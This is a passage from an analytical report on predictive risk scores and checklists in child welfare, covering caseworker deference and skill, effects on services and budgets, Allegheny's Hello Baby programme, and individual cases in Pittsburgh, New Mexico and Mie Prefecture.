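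Bosk attributes the pattern partly to status at work, so newer staff may have had the skill to form sound opinions but felt less entitled to act on them. Many used their judgement while deciding whether there was enough evidence to confirm maltreatment, before the checklist could affect the outcome. One worker found a home with rubbish piled five feet high and, with a supervisor's permission, kept the investigation open for six months while helping the mother clear it. Others arranged for children to live elsewhere under informal safety plans before the investigation ended. These separations could be left out of foster care figures.

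One worker in Bosk's interviews took a printed copy of the checklist on most visits and asked parents its questions. A recruit who did only that might never learn to follow up an odd answer or notice something the form left out. But the form could also remind a recruit to ask about violence at home. The interviews can't show which effect was larger, because Bosk did not follow workers over time.

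Whether workers can act on their judgement also depends on the state's rules. In *The goldilocks problem*, Bosk and Feely (2020) compared two states that used the same risk assessment. They argue that differences in its use came from policy, not from individual workers, because the tool gave little guidance on what to do when a score and a worker's judgement conflicted. In *What Counts?*, Bosk (2016) argues that having no formal way to lower a score probably leads to overestimates of risk and may make needless removals more likely. The study did not measure removals, so this is a reasonable prediction rather than a finding.

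### Scores that disagreed with the case notes

If workers rely on a form instead of their own judgement, their written notes should generally agree with it. Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) tested this in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, using data from about 2,000 cases in Washington State. Caseworkers there had rated families on a checklist, the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, and written notes about them.

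The notes and the checklist often differed. When the notes described an unsafe home, the checklist recorded no risk on that item 32 percent of the time. The figure was 23 percent for a lack of basic resources and 4 percent for medical evidence of medical neglect. In the other direction, when the notes indicated no risk from a child's inability to protect themselves, the checklist showed at least moderate risk 45 percent of the time.

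The same caseworker usually produced both records and either could be right, so these aren't error rates. The two records could also describe different things. Saxena and colleagues give the example of a worker who records sexual abuse as high risk on the checklist but writes that the child is now safe because a parent has stepped in. The mismatch suggests that workers kept forming their own view of a family while filling in the form. It could also mean that they filled it in carelessly, which would make the scores less useful but wouldn't show that workers had lost skill.

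The ratings also contained the workers' own impressions. The caseworker's judgement of a parent's cooperation with the agency was one of the strongest predictors of the overall risk rating. If developers train a newer model on such ratings, a worker who defers to its score is partly deferring to what earlier colleagues thought of other parents.

This evidence applies only partly to predictive risk models. Allegheny's screeners can't easily change a score to fit a decision, because the score comes mostly from existing records. They also don't have to organise a conversation around a long checklist.

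### Senior and junior screeners in Allegheny

*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examined whether experience affected how Allegheny's screeners used the AFST. It covered 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019, excluding those where the law or county rules gave screeners no choice. Senior screeners had handled at least 300 referrals before the county introduced the tool and at least 300 after. Junior screeners had started after the tool was introduced and had handled at least 300. All other screeners were classed as temporary.

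| | Senior | Junior | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of screeners | 11 | 16 | 49 |
| Share of referrals | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| Average score on the screen | 13.3 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Rise in investigation rate per extra point of score, in percentage points | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Rise in investigation rate when the displayed score was too low, in percentage points | 14 | 15 | 14 |

Senior screeners investigated more often than junior ones at the same score. At a score of 13, the raw gap was about 12 percentage points. It fell to about 6 points when Cheng and Chouldechova compared referrals with similar allegations and families, and allowed for the month and the supervisor. The adjusted gap was nearly 10 points at a score of 1 and about 4 points at a score of 20. (One sentence in the paper says that junior screeners investigated more, but its own results contradict this.)

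The gap narrowed at higher scores because junior screeners' decisions followed the score slightly more closely. Other things being equal, the investigation rate rose by about 21 percentage points for junior screeners and 15 for senior ones between scores of 1 and 20. This would be expected if people who had never screened without the tool relied on it more.

Temporary staff followed the score no more closely than senior staff did. If inexperience alone made people rely on the score, many temporary staff should have relied on it heavily. They also used the tool less often, which may have given them less chance to come to rely on it.

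The results don't show that newer staff had lost judgement or failed to develop it. The study began after the tool's launch, so it can't show whether new screeners also investigated less often than their senior colleagues before 2016. New employees might rely on any official guidance, such as a paper checklist or a supervisor's advice, until they gain confidence. Senior screeners had also stayed in the job, and may have differed from those who left.

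Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced screeners. The average scores were similar, but a score doesn't show whether the caller was frightened or the account was confusing. If experienced screeners received more worrying calls, they would be expected to investigate more often even if all screeners were equally skilled.

The study also did not measure the quality of decisions. Senior screeners may have recognised danger that junior ones missed, or they may have sent investigators to families who didn't need a visit. The staff who had only ever worked with the tool ordered fewer investigations, although some critics fear that reliance on scores leads to more removals.

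The most direct test of skill in the study is how screeners responded to the software fault that displayed wrong scores. All three groups investigated more often when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct, and the increase was almost the same in each group. This partly answers Fogliato and colleagues' question about whether people hired later would catch as many errors. Junior screeners seem to have known how to look beyond the score, at least in the tool's first two years. However, the families whose displayed scores were too low were probably riskier, and might have alarmed any screener, whatever their skill.

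### How turnover complicates the evidence

Staff turnover makes it hard to measure whether workers lose skill over time. According to a figure that Saxena and colleagues cite, child welfare caseworkers in the United States have on average less than two years' experience in their positions. If 30 percent of an office's screeners leave each year, and each is equally likely to leave, only about 17 percent of the original group will remain after five years, which gives researchers few people to test. With turnover that high, the more important question for most agencies is probably whether new staff learn to judge cases.

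Turnover can also make it look as if individuals have changed when they haven't. If the workers who most dislike a score resign and more trusting people replace them, the office's decisions will follow the score more closely, even though nobody's judgement has changed. Inexperienced staff might also make worse decisions in an office that had never adopted a tool.

When many staff are new, a recruit will often be making the decision whether or not there is a score. A score might help the recruit by pointing to a history they would have missed. But if McLaughlin and Spiess are right about inexperienced decision-makers, the recruit is also more likely to follow a bad score.

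Experienced colleagues can pass on what they know, but their number was already falling in Allegheny. By the end of 2019, just over three years after the launch, the 11 senior screeners had handled only about two-fifths of the referrals in the study. Cheng and Chouldechova recommend training that preserves the knowledge of people who screened calls before the tool was introduced. The county could do this cheaply by having recruits assess some referrals before seeing the score and discuss their reasons with a senior screener. It could also keep those assessments and check whether they improved over the years.

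### Attention for the new allegation

A score could also help workers to exercise judgement. Grimon and Mills found "suggestive" evidence of this in the Larimer County discussion notes, and the novices in Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues' experiment learned to use details the model lacked. In *Knowing how to protect*, the British innovation charity Nesta calls the supposed conflict between research evidence and professional judgement "misplaced and outdated" and recommends tools that support decisions without replacing them.

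But the same saving of effort could make workers worse at noticing when a score is wrong, even if they become better at assessing new allegations. If a score summarises a family's history, workers may spend less time reading the records that seem to have helped Allegheny's screeners catch wrong scores.

### AI systems that write the notes

Recent research on AI in social work mostly covers software that records conversations and drafts notes, not risk scores. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published a study of these tools in February 2026. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) says the study drew on interviews with 39 social workers across 17 councils. A summary by CASCAIDr (2026) says that councils' evaluations mainly counted hours saved and assessments completed, and that there was almost no systematic evidence on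 skills or deskilling.

The institute's Imogen Parker argues in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) that the tools could give social workers considerably more time with the people in their care. If so, they might get more practice at the part of the job that depends most on judgement. However, Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* reports that educators are concerned about critical thinking and over-reliance on AI. These are informed predictions, not measurements of what social workers can do after using the software.

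Caseworkers might lose professional judgement if software writes their notes for them. Researchers quoted in University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* point out that taking notes by hand helps clinicians reason about what a patient has said. Leaving the task to software can reduce how much clinicians remember and how well they develop their skills, and some have reported not recognising their own notes. A caseworker writing up a home visit also has to decide what mattered and what remains uncertain, and may do less of that thinking when only correcting a draft, especially if rushed.

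Caseworkers still need their own judgement because software can't yet replace it reliably. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models helped to trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which notes contained information about a family's goals. The models performed worse as cases became more complex. Caseworkers could catch these mistakes if they know the file, but probably not if they have read only the software's summary.

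## Whether scores move money and services away from families

Even a caseworker with good judgement can do little for a family if there is no help to offer, and critics argue that scores make this problem worse. Kath Xu of the ACLU questioned the price of the tool itself, but scores could also reduce the help families receive in two less visible ways. A high score could lead workers to remove a child whose family they would otherwise have helped at home. An agency that investigates and removes more children might also spend more on that work and less on therapy or childcare. The field trials offer some evidence on the choice between help and removal, but effects on budgets are much harder to trace.

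### Help for high-scoring families in the two trials

In Larimer County, showing teams the scores did not change the total amount of help that families received, but Grimon and Mills found one change in who received it. Compared with teams without scores, teams with scores appeared to open fewer prevention cases for high-scoring children and more for low-scoring ones.

Families with the highest predicted risk got less of this kind of help, which is partly what critics would expect. It is less clear that harsher measures replaced it, since investigations of high-scoring children didn't rise and the trial was too small to show whether removals did. Many high-scoring families had a long history with the agency, so teams may have thought that offering the same help again would achieve little. A low score may also have made teams more comfortable offering help to a family they might otherwise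 have investigated.

The loss of prevention cases did not visibly harm high-scoring children. Hospital visits linked to maltreatment seem to have fallen most among the fifth of children with the highest scores, and teams also opened fewer prevention cases at that end of the scale. Grimon and Mills conclude that the change in prevention cases can't explain the fall in harm.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports that in Northampton County, both services and placements rose for the children at highest predicted risk. If supervisors had simply replaced help with removal, services should have fallen.

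But group totals can hide some cases in which foster care replaces in-home services. Suppose that without scores, 35 of 100 high-risk children enter foster care, 30 get in-home services and 35 get neither. With scores, the numbers are 40, 35 and 25. Supervisors may have acted on ten children who would have got neither, placing five in foster care and arranging in-home services for the other five. Or they may have placed five children who would have got in-home services, and arranged those services for ten who would have got neither. The totals are the same, but critics would be right about five families in the second case, because foster care replaced the services they would have got.

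Services can also follow from a placement. Courts often expect parents to complete drug treatment or a parenting course before a child returns home, so more placements could by themselves lead to more services. Counting services only for families whose children stayed at home would show how much of the increase was help that might have prevented a removal.

### Virginia's high-risk families

Many families whom agencies consider high-risk get no in-home help, whatever tool the agencies use. According to official figures in All Virginia News (2026), Virginia opened in-home services cases for 31 percent of high-risk referrals in 2025, up from 23 percent in 2024. These referrals, rated high or very high risk, made up 25 percent of valid referrals in both years. About 17 percent of all valid referrals in 2025 were therefore high-risk but did not lead to an in-home case.

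These figures show a gap in services, but they don't show that scores caused it. They include no comparison with similar families who had no rating, and the share of families getting help went up. They also leave out other help, such as referrals to community organisations. The state still labels the documents as drafts.

More detailed state data for the year to June 2025 suggest one reason for the gap. Some Virginia families go through a family assessment, a less formal alternative to an investigation. In those assessments, workers recorded that services were not needed for 47 percent of entries rated very high risk (1,530 of 3,244) and 53 percent of entries rated high risk.

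Some of these judgements could be right, because a parent with many old reports can have a high rating and no pressing need today. Workers might also record that a family needs nothing when they know there is nothing to offer. Either way, Virginia's workers did not treat a high rating as proof that a family needed services, and the rating did not guarantee help.

### How federal money is divided

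Federal funding for child welfare favoured foster care long before any agency used a predictive risk model. Under Title IV-E of the Social Security Act, the federal government reimburses states for part of the cost of each eligible child in foster care, with no overall limit, while most other federal money for child welfare comes in fixed amounts. Eligibility has long depended on whether the child's parents would have met the income rules of a welfare programme that ended in 1996, so states are not reimbursed under Title IV-E for many of the children they place.

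According to Child Welfare Monitor, a blog on child welfare policy, Title IV-E money was once reserved for foster care and subsidised adoption. From 1994, waivers allowed some other uses. The Family First Prevention Services Act of 2018 then let every state spend the money on parenting programmes in the home, mental health care, drug treatment, and helping relatives who are raising a child find support. By April 2023, 28 states had included at least one home-visiting programme in their plans.

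The act funds only programmes that a federal clearinghouse has approved as evidence-based. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) points out that the money is for families whose child is already at imminent risk of placement. It therefore goes more towards preventing removals after something has gone wrong than towards preventing the maltreatment itself. It also doesn't cover rent, ordinary childcare or cash, which are among the things critics of scores would rather fund.

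Federal cost-sharing can affect a state's choice between foster care and services that keep a child at home. In an invented example, a year of foster care costs $30,000, and a year of childcare that would let the child stay safely at home costs $12,000. If the federal government pays half the foster care bill and none of the childcare bill, the state pays $15,000 for foster care or $12,000 for childcare. Choosing childcare saves $18,000 overall but only $3,000 for the state. If the childcare cost $18,000, the state would save money by placing the child, even though placement would cost more overall.

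That incentive applies to states and agencies, since a caseworker gains nothing from a federal reimbursement. Font and Putnam-Hornstein (2026), in *Foster care, in CT and elsewhere, is getting a bad rap*, argue that caseworkers are in fact "heavily disincentivized" from placing children. Both things could be true, with funding rules making placement cheaper for the agency while the pressures on individual staff discourage it. (The article is an opinion piece, and Putnam-Hornstein helped to build Allegheny's tool.)

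State legislatures can make it even harder to move money. The Maryland General Assembly's *Analysis of the FY 2027 Maryland Executive Budget* (2026) recommended that extra state funds for foster care payments be used only for those payments. Under such a rule, an agency that placed fewer children than expected couldn't spend the savings on therapy. The analysis also requested an update on how Maryland was carrying out the Family First Act.

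### Whether budgets follow the scores

No study links the adoption of a risk score to a shift in an agency's budget. The link is plausible if scores increase removals, as they did for the highest-risk children in Northampton. The county would then have to pay its share of each extra placement, and the money might come out of services without anyone deciding to cut them. But services also increased in Northampton, and nobody has published what either increase cost or which budget the money came from.

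The 121 counties in Eiermann's study adopted their tools at different times, so researchers could test for a shift in spending by comparing how the share spent on foster care changed in counties that had just adopted a tool and in counties that had not yet adopted one.

Allegheny County DHS expects $335 million in 2026–27 for all its services to children and families. In 2021–22, 63 percent of its main child welfare budget went to outside organisations, and 44 percent of that was for prevention and keeping families together (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Those contracted services therefore took up about 28 percent of the budget five years after the AFST was launched. It would be more useful to know whether that share has risen or fallen since 2016, though even a clear change could have had many causes.

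The county's recent plans favour giving families more help. Until 2023, most families could get services from the child-protection office only after a caseworker had opened a case. Allegheny County DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) reports that the county now offers transport, household goods and support at home during an investigation. In 2024–25, 1,759 families received this help, and 78 percent of them never had a case opened.

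Early help may have prevented far fewer cases than the county implies when it presents that 78 percent as a significant effect, because most investigated families avoid a case anyway. In Fogliato and colleagues' data from the AFST's first 17 months, about two-thirds of investigated referrals led neither to services nor to the reopening of an old case. The two figures are close, though they cover different years and kinds of referral. The families did still get help, which has some value in itself.

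Other public spending may affect these families more than the tool does. The same plan estimates that federal cuts to Medicaid and food assistance could increase neglect referrals by 20 to 30 percent within a year. The county bases this partly on a 2006 study of cuts to income support. It was asking the state for money at the time, so it had a reason to estimate high. Still, even half that increase would strain the services budget far more than a software contract would.

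### What the tools cost

Grimon and Mills put the cost of the Larimer tool at about $280,000 over two years, plus $15,000 a year for maintenance after that. Allegheny's tool had cost more than $1 million by the time Xu questioned it in 2022. The county had spread that cost over several years, and $1 million is about 0.3 percent of what it expects to spend on children and families in 2026–27 alone.

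The sums are small for an agency but not for the families who might have received the money. According to Lysy's *Hello Baby*, a retelling of a federal profile, one of Allegheny's partner organisations gives families a single payment of up to $2,500. The $280,000 spent in Larimer would cover 112 payments at that maximum, and a million dollars would cover 400.

Families might not have received this money even if the county had never built a tool. Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) thanks several foundations for helping to pay for the AFST and its evaluation. The foundations might have given the same amount for therapy, or they might have been interested only in the tool.

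Federal spending also heavily favours services. Two months after the government awarded its $6 million for predictive analytics pilots, *More Families to Benefit From Evidence-Based Home Visiting* (Shapiro, 2026) reported $525 million for the federal home-visiting programme, nearly 90 times as much.

Grimon and Mills argue that the Larimer tool saves public money. They estimate that it kept about 20 children out of the 1 percent who suffered the most harm. They value each case of maltreatment avoided at $62,500 or more in special education, criminal justice and health care costs, for a total of at least $1.25 million. The tool would cover its cost if it prevented five cases.

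The estimate is fragile because it relies on a comparison the researchers hadn't planned and counts every child kept out of the worst 1 percent as a child who was never maltreated. Grimon and Mills acknowledge that many of these children may already have been victims. They reply that a quarter of the savings would still be enough, but that is about $312,000, only slightly more than the cost. The savings would also go mostly to schools, courts and health services, so the child-protection agency wouldn't have more to spend on families unless someone gave it the money.

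A tool's contract price does not include the cost of staff time spent acting on its scores, such as time spent on extra investigations. The tools did not raise the overall investigation rate in Allegheny or Larimer, so this cost seems to have been modest in both places. It could be larger where a flag triggers extra reviews, as in Los Angeles and New York.

### What therapy, parenting programmes, childcare and cash achieve

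The complaint about cost assumes that money does more good when agencies spend it on families. That is probably true of some services but not all. *Effect of the SafeCare intervention on parenting outcomes among parents*, by Whitaker, Self-Brown and colleagues, cites several large trials in which the usual services had little effect on repeat maltreatment, placements or the return of children to their parents. These services tend to be unstructured. A worker visits, offers emotional support, deals with the latest crisis and refers the family elsewhere.

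Some structured therapies have done much better. In parent–child interaction therapy, a therapist coaches a parent through an earpiece while the parent plays with the child. Chaffin and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 110 physically abusive parents to this therapy, to the therapy with extra services, or to a standard parenting group. Over a median of 850 days, 19 percent of the parents who had the therapy alone were reported again for physical abuse, compared with 49 percent of those in the standard group. The trial was small and included only physically abusive parents, whereas most referrals concern neglect.

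Whitaker and colleagues tested SafeCare, an 18-session programme that teaches parents of young children about health, safety at home and positive interaction. They randomly assigned teams of workers at nine agencies either to deliver SafeCare or to continue as usual, and surveyed 288 parents. After six months, parents in the SafeCare group had improved more at praising and encouraging good behaviour (by 0.46 standard deviations) and at preventing problems (by 0.25). They also reported lower levels of two kinds of stress. No measure of neglect differed between the groups.

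The trial had too few families to rule out a modest effect on neglect. The researchers had planned for 960 families, and nearly 40 percent of the parents who joined did not complete the second survey. Where records existed, families had completed an average of only eight SafeCare sessions. The trial also relied on parents' self-reports and did not measure later maltreatment or removals. Whitaker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which SafeCare reduced both.

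Home visiting has a similarly mixed record. Vaithianathan and colleagues describe a 2017 review of randomised trials that found statistically significant reductions in maltreatment for only two programmes, Nurse-Family Partnership and Healthy Families New York. Both send visitors to low-income mothers from pregnancy until the child is about two. More recent versions of Nurse-Family Partnership have not reproduced the early long-term benefits, and related programmes elsewhere have had inconsistent results. The parents most likely to have a child removed are those who face addiction, mental illness and violence all at once, and there is very little good research on them.

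The evidence on childcare assistance is encouraging but weaker in design. Yang and colleagues (2019) followed low-income mothers and found that each extra month of childcare subsidy was associated with 16 percent lower odds of a neglect report in the following year. The study was not randomized, and mothers who kept a subsidy for longer probably also had steadier jobs, which could reduce neglect reports even if the childcare had no effect.

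Studies of cash have stronger designs. In a Wisconsin experiment, randomly chosen mothers on welfare could keep all the child support that fathers paid, while the state kept part of it for others. Cancian, Yang and Slack (2013) found that mothers who could keep it all were about 10 percent less likely to have a child in a report that the agency screened in. In Alaska, every resident gets a yearly payment whose size varies with the state's investment returns. Bullinger, Packham and Raissian (2023) used that variation to estimate that an extra $1,000 in a child's first months made a referral by age three 2 percentage points less likely, also a drop of about 10 percent.

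If Larimer County had given the $280,000 it spent on the tool to 280 families with newborns, the cash would have prevented referrals for five or six children at Alaska's rate. Grimon and Mills estimate that the tool kept about 20 children from the worst harm. These outcomes are too different to compare fairly, and the cash would also have helped all 280 families in other ways. But if the tool's estimated benefits are real, it does not seem to have been an obvious waste of money. If they are not, almost any of these services would have been a better use of it.

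Neither cash study shows an effect on removals, which are much rarer than reports. Harvard Law Today's *Can small monthly payments help keep families together?* (2026) describes research at Harvard Law School's Access to Justice Lab on guaranteed income in neglect cases. That research may help show whether cash payments affect removals.

### Hello Baby, a score that leads to an offer of help

Allegheny County has used a second predictive risk model since 2020 to decide which new parents to offer help. The programme, called Hello Baby, is voluntary and lasts until the child turns three. The county's reasoning, given in Allegheny County DHS's *Hello Baby Update* (2023), is that nobody had reported the family beforehand in about half of the cases in which a child died or nearly died, so even perfect decisions at the hotline would have missed those children.

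The model estimates the chance that a newborn will enter foster care before age three. It runs about six weeks after the birth, using birth records and county data on matters such as earlier referrals, homelessness and jail. Lysy describes how the score determines the level of help.

| Score | Level | Help on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Universal | Information at the hospital, a phone line, and text messages with a volunteer mentor |
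| 17 or 18 | Family support | Local centres with home visiting, housing and legal help, nappies and food |
| 19 or 20 | Priority | A team including a social worker and a family coach, with faster access to childcare, housing and treatment |

Families can also get intensive help through a hospital referral. The county has added emergency help with rent and childcare, which some staff and residents criticised as "building dependency".

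The model ranks families unusually well. In Vaithianathan and colleagues' test data, the 5 percent of newborns with the highest scores accounted for 54 percent of the children removed by age three, though only about 20 percent of those high-scoring newborns were removed. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) Choosing families by poverty or the mother's age would have found far fewer of the children at risk.

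Four out of five families in the top group would therefore have kept their child anyway. An error of that kind at a hotline can send an investigator to the family's home, but in Hello Baby it leads to an unnecessary offer of help, which the family can refuse. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, the main downside is that a family with greater needs might miss out on a place.

Critics object to the scoring itself. Parents receive a notice at the hospital and must send back a postcard if they don't want the county to use their records. A tired parent with a newborn may easily overlook it. Richard Wexler, who runs the advocacy group National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, has argued that the county should use records only if parents opt in, and that it is in effect rating almost every child at birth. In an ethical review for Allegheny County (2020), Daro judged the programme well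 aligned with current thinking on prevention, but noted that its use of a predictive model set it apart from others.

The county has tried to keep the scores away from child protection. Child Welfare Monitor's *Hello Baby* explains that the planners agreed not to share them beyond programme staff, store them or use them for any child welfare purpose. That prevents a hotline screener from deferring to a newborn's score. But a home visitor can still report a concern, as the law requires many professionals to do, so accepting help brings some risk of an investigation.

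By mid-2025, 3,166 families were taking part in the programme. Huhr, Wulczyn and Zhou (2026), in *Hello Baby*, compared children born while it was running with children born in the county before it. Investigations and substantiated investigations fell significantly (p < 0.0021 for each), but foster care placements did not. Wulczyn (2026), in *Infants, Risk, and Well-Being*, explains that the evaluation counted only events in the child's first year, so it would have missed any later effect on placements.

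The county's budget plan credits Hello Baby with more than this evidence supports. It lists the programme among the initiatives responsible for recent progress in reducing placements, and cites the same evaluation for the fall in investigations, but omits the evaluation's result for placements.

Even the fall in investigations may have had other causes. Hello Baby began during the COVID-19 pandemic, when parents had less contact with the people who usually report concerns, and the programme had to stop home visits for a time. Huhr and colleagues compared Allegheny only with its own past, and they say the improvement would have to last before they could make a stronger claim about its cause.

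The programme's staged expansion would allow a better test. Until February 2022, the more intensive help was available only in the Mon Valley, home to about a quarter of the county's population. The pandemic affected the whole county, so researchers could compare high-scoring newborns in the Mon Valley with those elsewhere in the county during that period. Following both groups to age three would also show whether the offer of help prevented any removals.

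## Individual cases and withdrawn tools

Public criticism of the tools relies less on trials or spending data than on individual cases in which a child was removed from a parent or died after someone consulted a score. Agencies rarely disclose the score.

### Scores that families cannot see

In its April 2022 investigation, the Associated Press tried to find out how Allegheny County's tool had affected particular families. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh attorney who defends parents in family court, said some clients had asked whether the county was watching them because they used public assistance, but Frank couldn't tell them. The reporters also had an analysis by Carnegie Mellon University researchers, who found that scores from the tool's first 21 months would have sent 32.5 percent of Black children reported for neglect to "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8 percent of white children.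 The county didn't challenge those figures, but Erin Dalton called the scenario hypothetical.

The reporters could not identify any family that the tool had flagged for mandatory investigation, or any flagged case that had ended in foster care. Family courts hold closed hearings and seal their records, and the county doesn't tell parents their scores. The investigation raised serious questions about racial disparities and secrecy, but it contained no example of a worker removing a child because of a score.

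Dalton opposed giving parents their scores because doing so might discourage them from seeking services. Bruce Noel, who oversees the county's screeners, was torn because the tool is so complex. The county's other worry, that a score could influence a judge, is reasonable given Trail's experiment. But withholding scores also prevents parents from finding out whether a score influenced an earlier decision. Thad Paul, a manager in Larimer County, thought it "unethical not to share the score with families". A county could address both concerns by disclosing the score once the court case is over.

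### The Hackneys' daughter

The case critics cite most often began in October 2021, when Andrew and Lauren Hackney took their baby daughter to a Pittsburgh hospital because she was refusing her bottle. Both parents have intellectual disabilities. Doctors diagnosed dehydration and malnutrition.

*Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby* (Ward, 2024) describes what happened next, based mostly on the parents' lawsuit. On 10 November, the state hotline passed on a report that the parents and an aunt had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand how often the baby needed to eat. A caseworker interviewed the family and recorded two or three feeds a day. The parents say relatives shared the feeding and the baby ate six to nine times a day. A supervisor then applied for emergency custody, writing that the parents appeared to have intellectual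 disabilities and that no adult in the home had recognised the problem. The county took the baby the next day.

The Hackneys wondered whether the tool had singled them out, but officials would not disclose any score, according to Ho and Burke in *Not magic*. Their suspicion was plausible because the tool had used disability benefits and some psychiatric diagnoses as inputs. ACLU researchers also found that a record of using the county's mental health and similar services could raise a score by as much as three points. In the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023), the county defended using such data, saying they help predict removal.

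Frank, who represented Andrew Hackney, later alleged in ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* that when the couple asked how to get their daughter back, a caseworker told them, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk."

If the quotation is accurate, the caseworker had information that the county says it shows only to screeners and their supervisors. But Frank was giving a second-hand account, and the caseworker made the remark after the removal. The caseworker might have been describing an influence on the case, or using the machine to avoid explaining a decision that people had made. A report of a malnourished baby would probably have led to an investigation whatever the score, and the supervisor's written reasons could explain the removal on their own. Ward's account of the lawsuit doesn't mention a score.

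Federal civil rights attorneys began asking about the tool in autumn 2022, and Frank filed a discrimination complaint for the family that October. In January 2023, the county said it had not heard from the Justice Department. Frank says the department formally opened an investigation the following month, but the department declined to comment. In April 2026, Richard Wexler's advocacy group, NCCPR (2026), didn't know whether the investigation was still open, but doubted that it was.

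On 31 March 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit, according to WPXI (2026). The defendants (the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors) had argued that the couple could not sue them for their actions. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that the allegations are true. If the two sides exchange evidence, the parents' lawyers could ask for the score and question the caseworker under oath. A foster family now has legal custody of the girl.

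### Children left in danger in New Mexico

Workers can also defer to a tool by leaving a child in a place they consider dangerous. In January 2020, New Mexico introduced statewide a version of Structured Decision Making, the family of checklists that Gillingham studied in Queensland. Its safety checklist classifies a child as safe, safe with a plan, or unsafe, and workers may tick a danger only if they can observe or otherwise prove it.

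Ivy Woodward, a former supervisor at the state's child welfare agency, told Coda Story about a girl in foster care with her grandfather. The girl's mother had told Woodward that he had raped her when she herself was young. A caseworker from another office investigated and, using the tool, reported no reason for concern. The agency left the girl with him, and months later it became clear that he had been sexually abusing her. Woodward said that if a family "doesn't meet the score, you have to turn around and walk out".

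Woodward had concerns about the girl, but someone else filled in the checklist. That caseworker may have believed the girl was safe, which would be a mistake but not deference to the tool. Woodward also left the agency in the summer of 2020, only months after the statewide launch.

A review the agency commissioned is stronger evidence. Outside consultants examined five cases from 2021 in which children had died. Staff on those cases said the tool sometimes classified a child as safe when the worker had significant concerns about the family. The consultants wrote that staff felt unable to act on their concerns because "it would go against what the tool's output is". Barbara Vigil, then head of the agency, later told legislators that investigators had been treating the tool as "the end-all-be-all". The agency promised better training. Its head of research, Sarah Meadows, told Coda Story that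 a worker who feels strongly that a child is unsafe should not walk away.

The staff described having doubts, seeing the checklist's result contradict them, and being pressured not to act. They deferred to the checklist and left children at home, which the theory of equal pressure in both directions allows. But the agency was also trying to limit removals to extreme cases at the time, so some of the pressure may have come from that policy. Other staff didn't defer to the checklist. A former investigator said people clicked through it after making up their minds, much as some of the workers Bosk interviewed did.

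The death of four-year-old James Dunklee Cruz in December 2019 is harder to blame on deference to the tool. Two months earlier, he had arrived at a hospital with several injuries and named three people who had abused him. The tool, then in a pilot, classified him as "safe with a plan", and he stayed with his mother. One of the men he had named later killed him. The classification meant that the worker had identified at least one danger, so the tool had not rated him simply as safe. A wrongful death lawsuit alleges that investigators did not use accurate facts in the assessment. If so, their mistakes produced the result.

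### The death of a girl in Mie Prefecture

In May 2023, a four-year-old girl died in Tsu, Mie Prefecture, Japan, and police arrested her mother. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the prefecture had decided not to take the girl into temporary custody "based on an artificial intelligence assessment". Fox News put the rating at 39 percent and said the mother had seemed willing to accept guidance. The governor, quoted by Aitken (2023), said the figures were "only for reference".

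The system used data from about 13,000 past cases to show how often workers had taken children into custody in similar circumstances. The 39 percent rating therefore described workers' past decisions, not the girl's chance of coming to harm. Whether 39 percent was low depends on how often the prefecture took children into custody overall.

The official review contradicts the early reports. According to Mie Prefecture's *三重県児童虐待死亡事例等検証委員会報告書* (2024), staff made the decision in February 2022, 15 months before the girl died. Her nursery had reported bruises on both cheeks and both ears, and she had said that her mother caused them. The review committee found that staff barely used the AI result. The system normally gave its result the next day, and the login records showed no sign that the caseworker or their superiors had checked it on the day of the decision.

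The committee attributed the decision to more ordinary failures. Staff spoke to the mother at her front door before checking on the girl, and they trusted the mother's cooperative manner too much. On the risk assessment sheet, they ticked "no" for items they hadn't checked. The AI system used that sheet to find similar cases, so these unchecked answers may also have lowered its rating. If they did, the rating was not an independent check on the staff's judgment.

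The prefecture's existing rules should have prompted more caution. Mie Prefecture's *三重県におけるAIを活用した児童虐待支援システムの導入について*, a presentation about the system, lists injuries above the neck among the reasons to consider custody. It also describes a policy of accepting that some children will be taken into custody unnecessarily, because a child may die while staff wait to be certain.

Staff could have seen the rating later and found it reassuring, but by then they had much stronger warnings. The girl stopped attending nursery in July 2022, and the nursery asked the child guidance centre to visit her home, but the centre didn't go. On 17 May 2023, the centre realised it had not seen her for about ten months, and she died nine days later. The committee still recommended making better use of information technology, including AI.

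### From one case to many

A single case can prove that deference happens if it shows that a worker held a view, saw a result that contradicted it, and followed the result without learning anything new. The New Mexico review comes close to this standard. The Mie case doesn't meet it, because there is no sign that staff saw the rating before they decided. The Hackney case can't meet it while the score remains secret.

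Even a perfectly documented case would not show how often staff defer to a score. Suppose staff in one county do so wrongly 1,000 times a year, but secrecy keeps all but one of those cases from becoming public. Staff in another county do so wrongly ten times a year, but families there can see their scores, and one case becomes public. Both counties have one public case a year, although wrongful deference is 100 times as common in the first.

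The way a case becomes public also affects which kind of error it reveals. The New Mexico review began with children who had died, so it was likely to find decisions that had left children in danger. A review of children whom courts had quickly sent home would be more likely to find needless removals. Lawsuits by parents also tend to reveal needless interventions rather than missed dangers, because parents have little reason to sue over an investigation that never happened.

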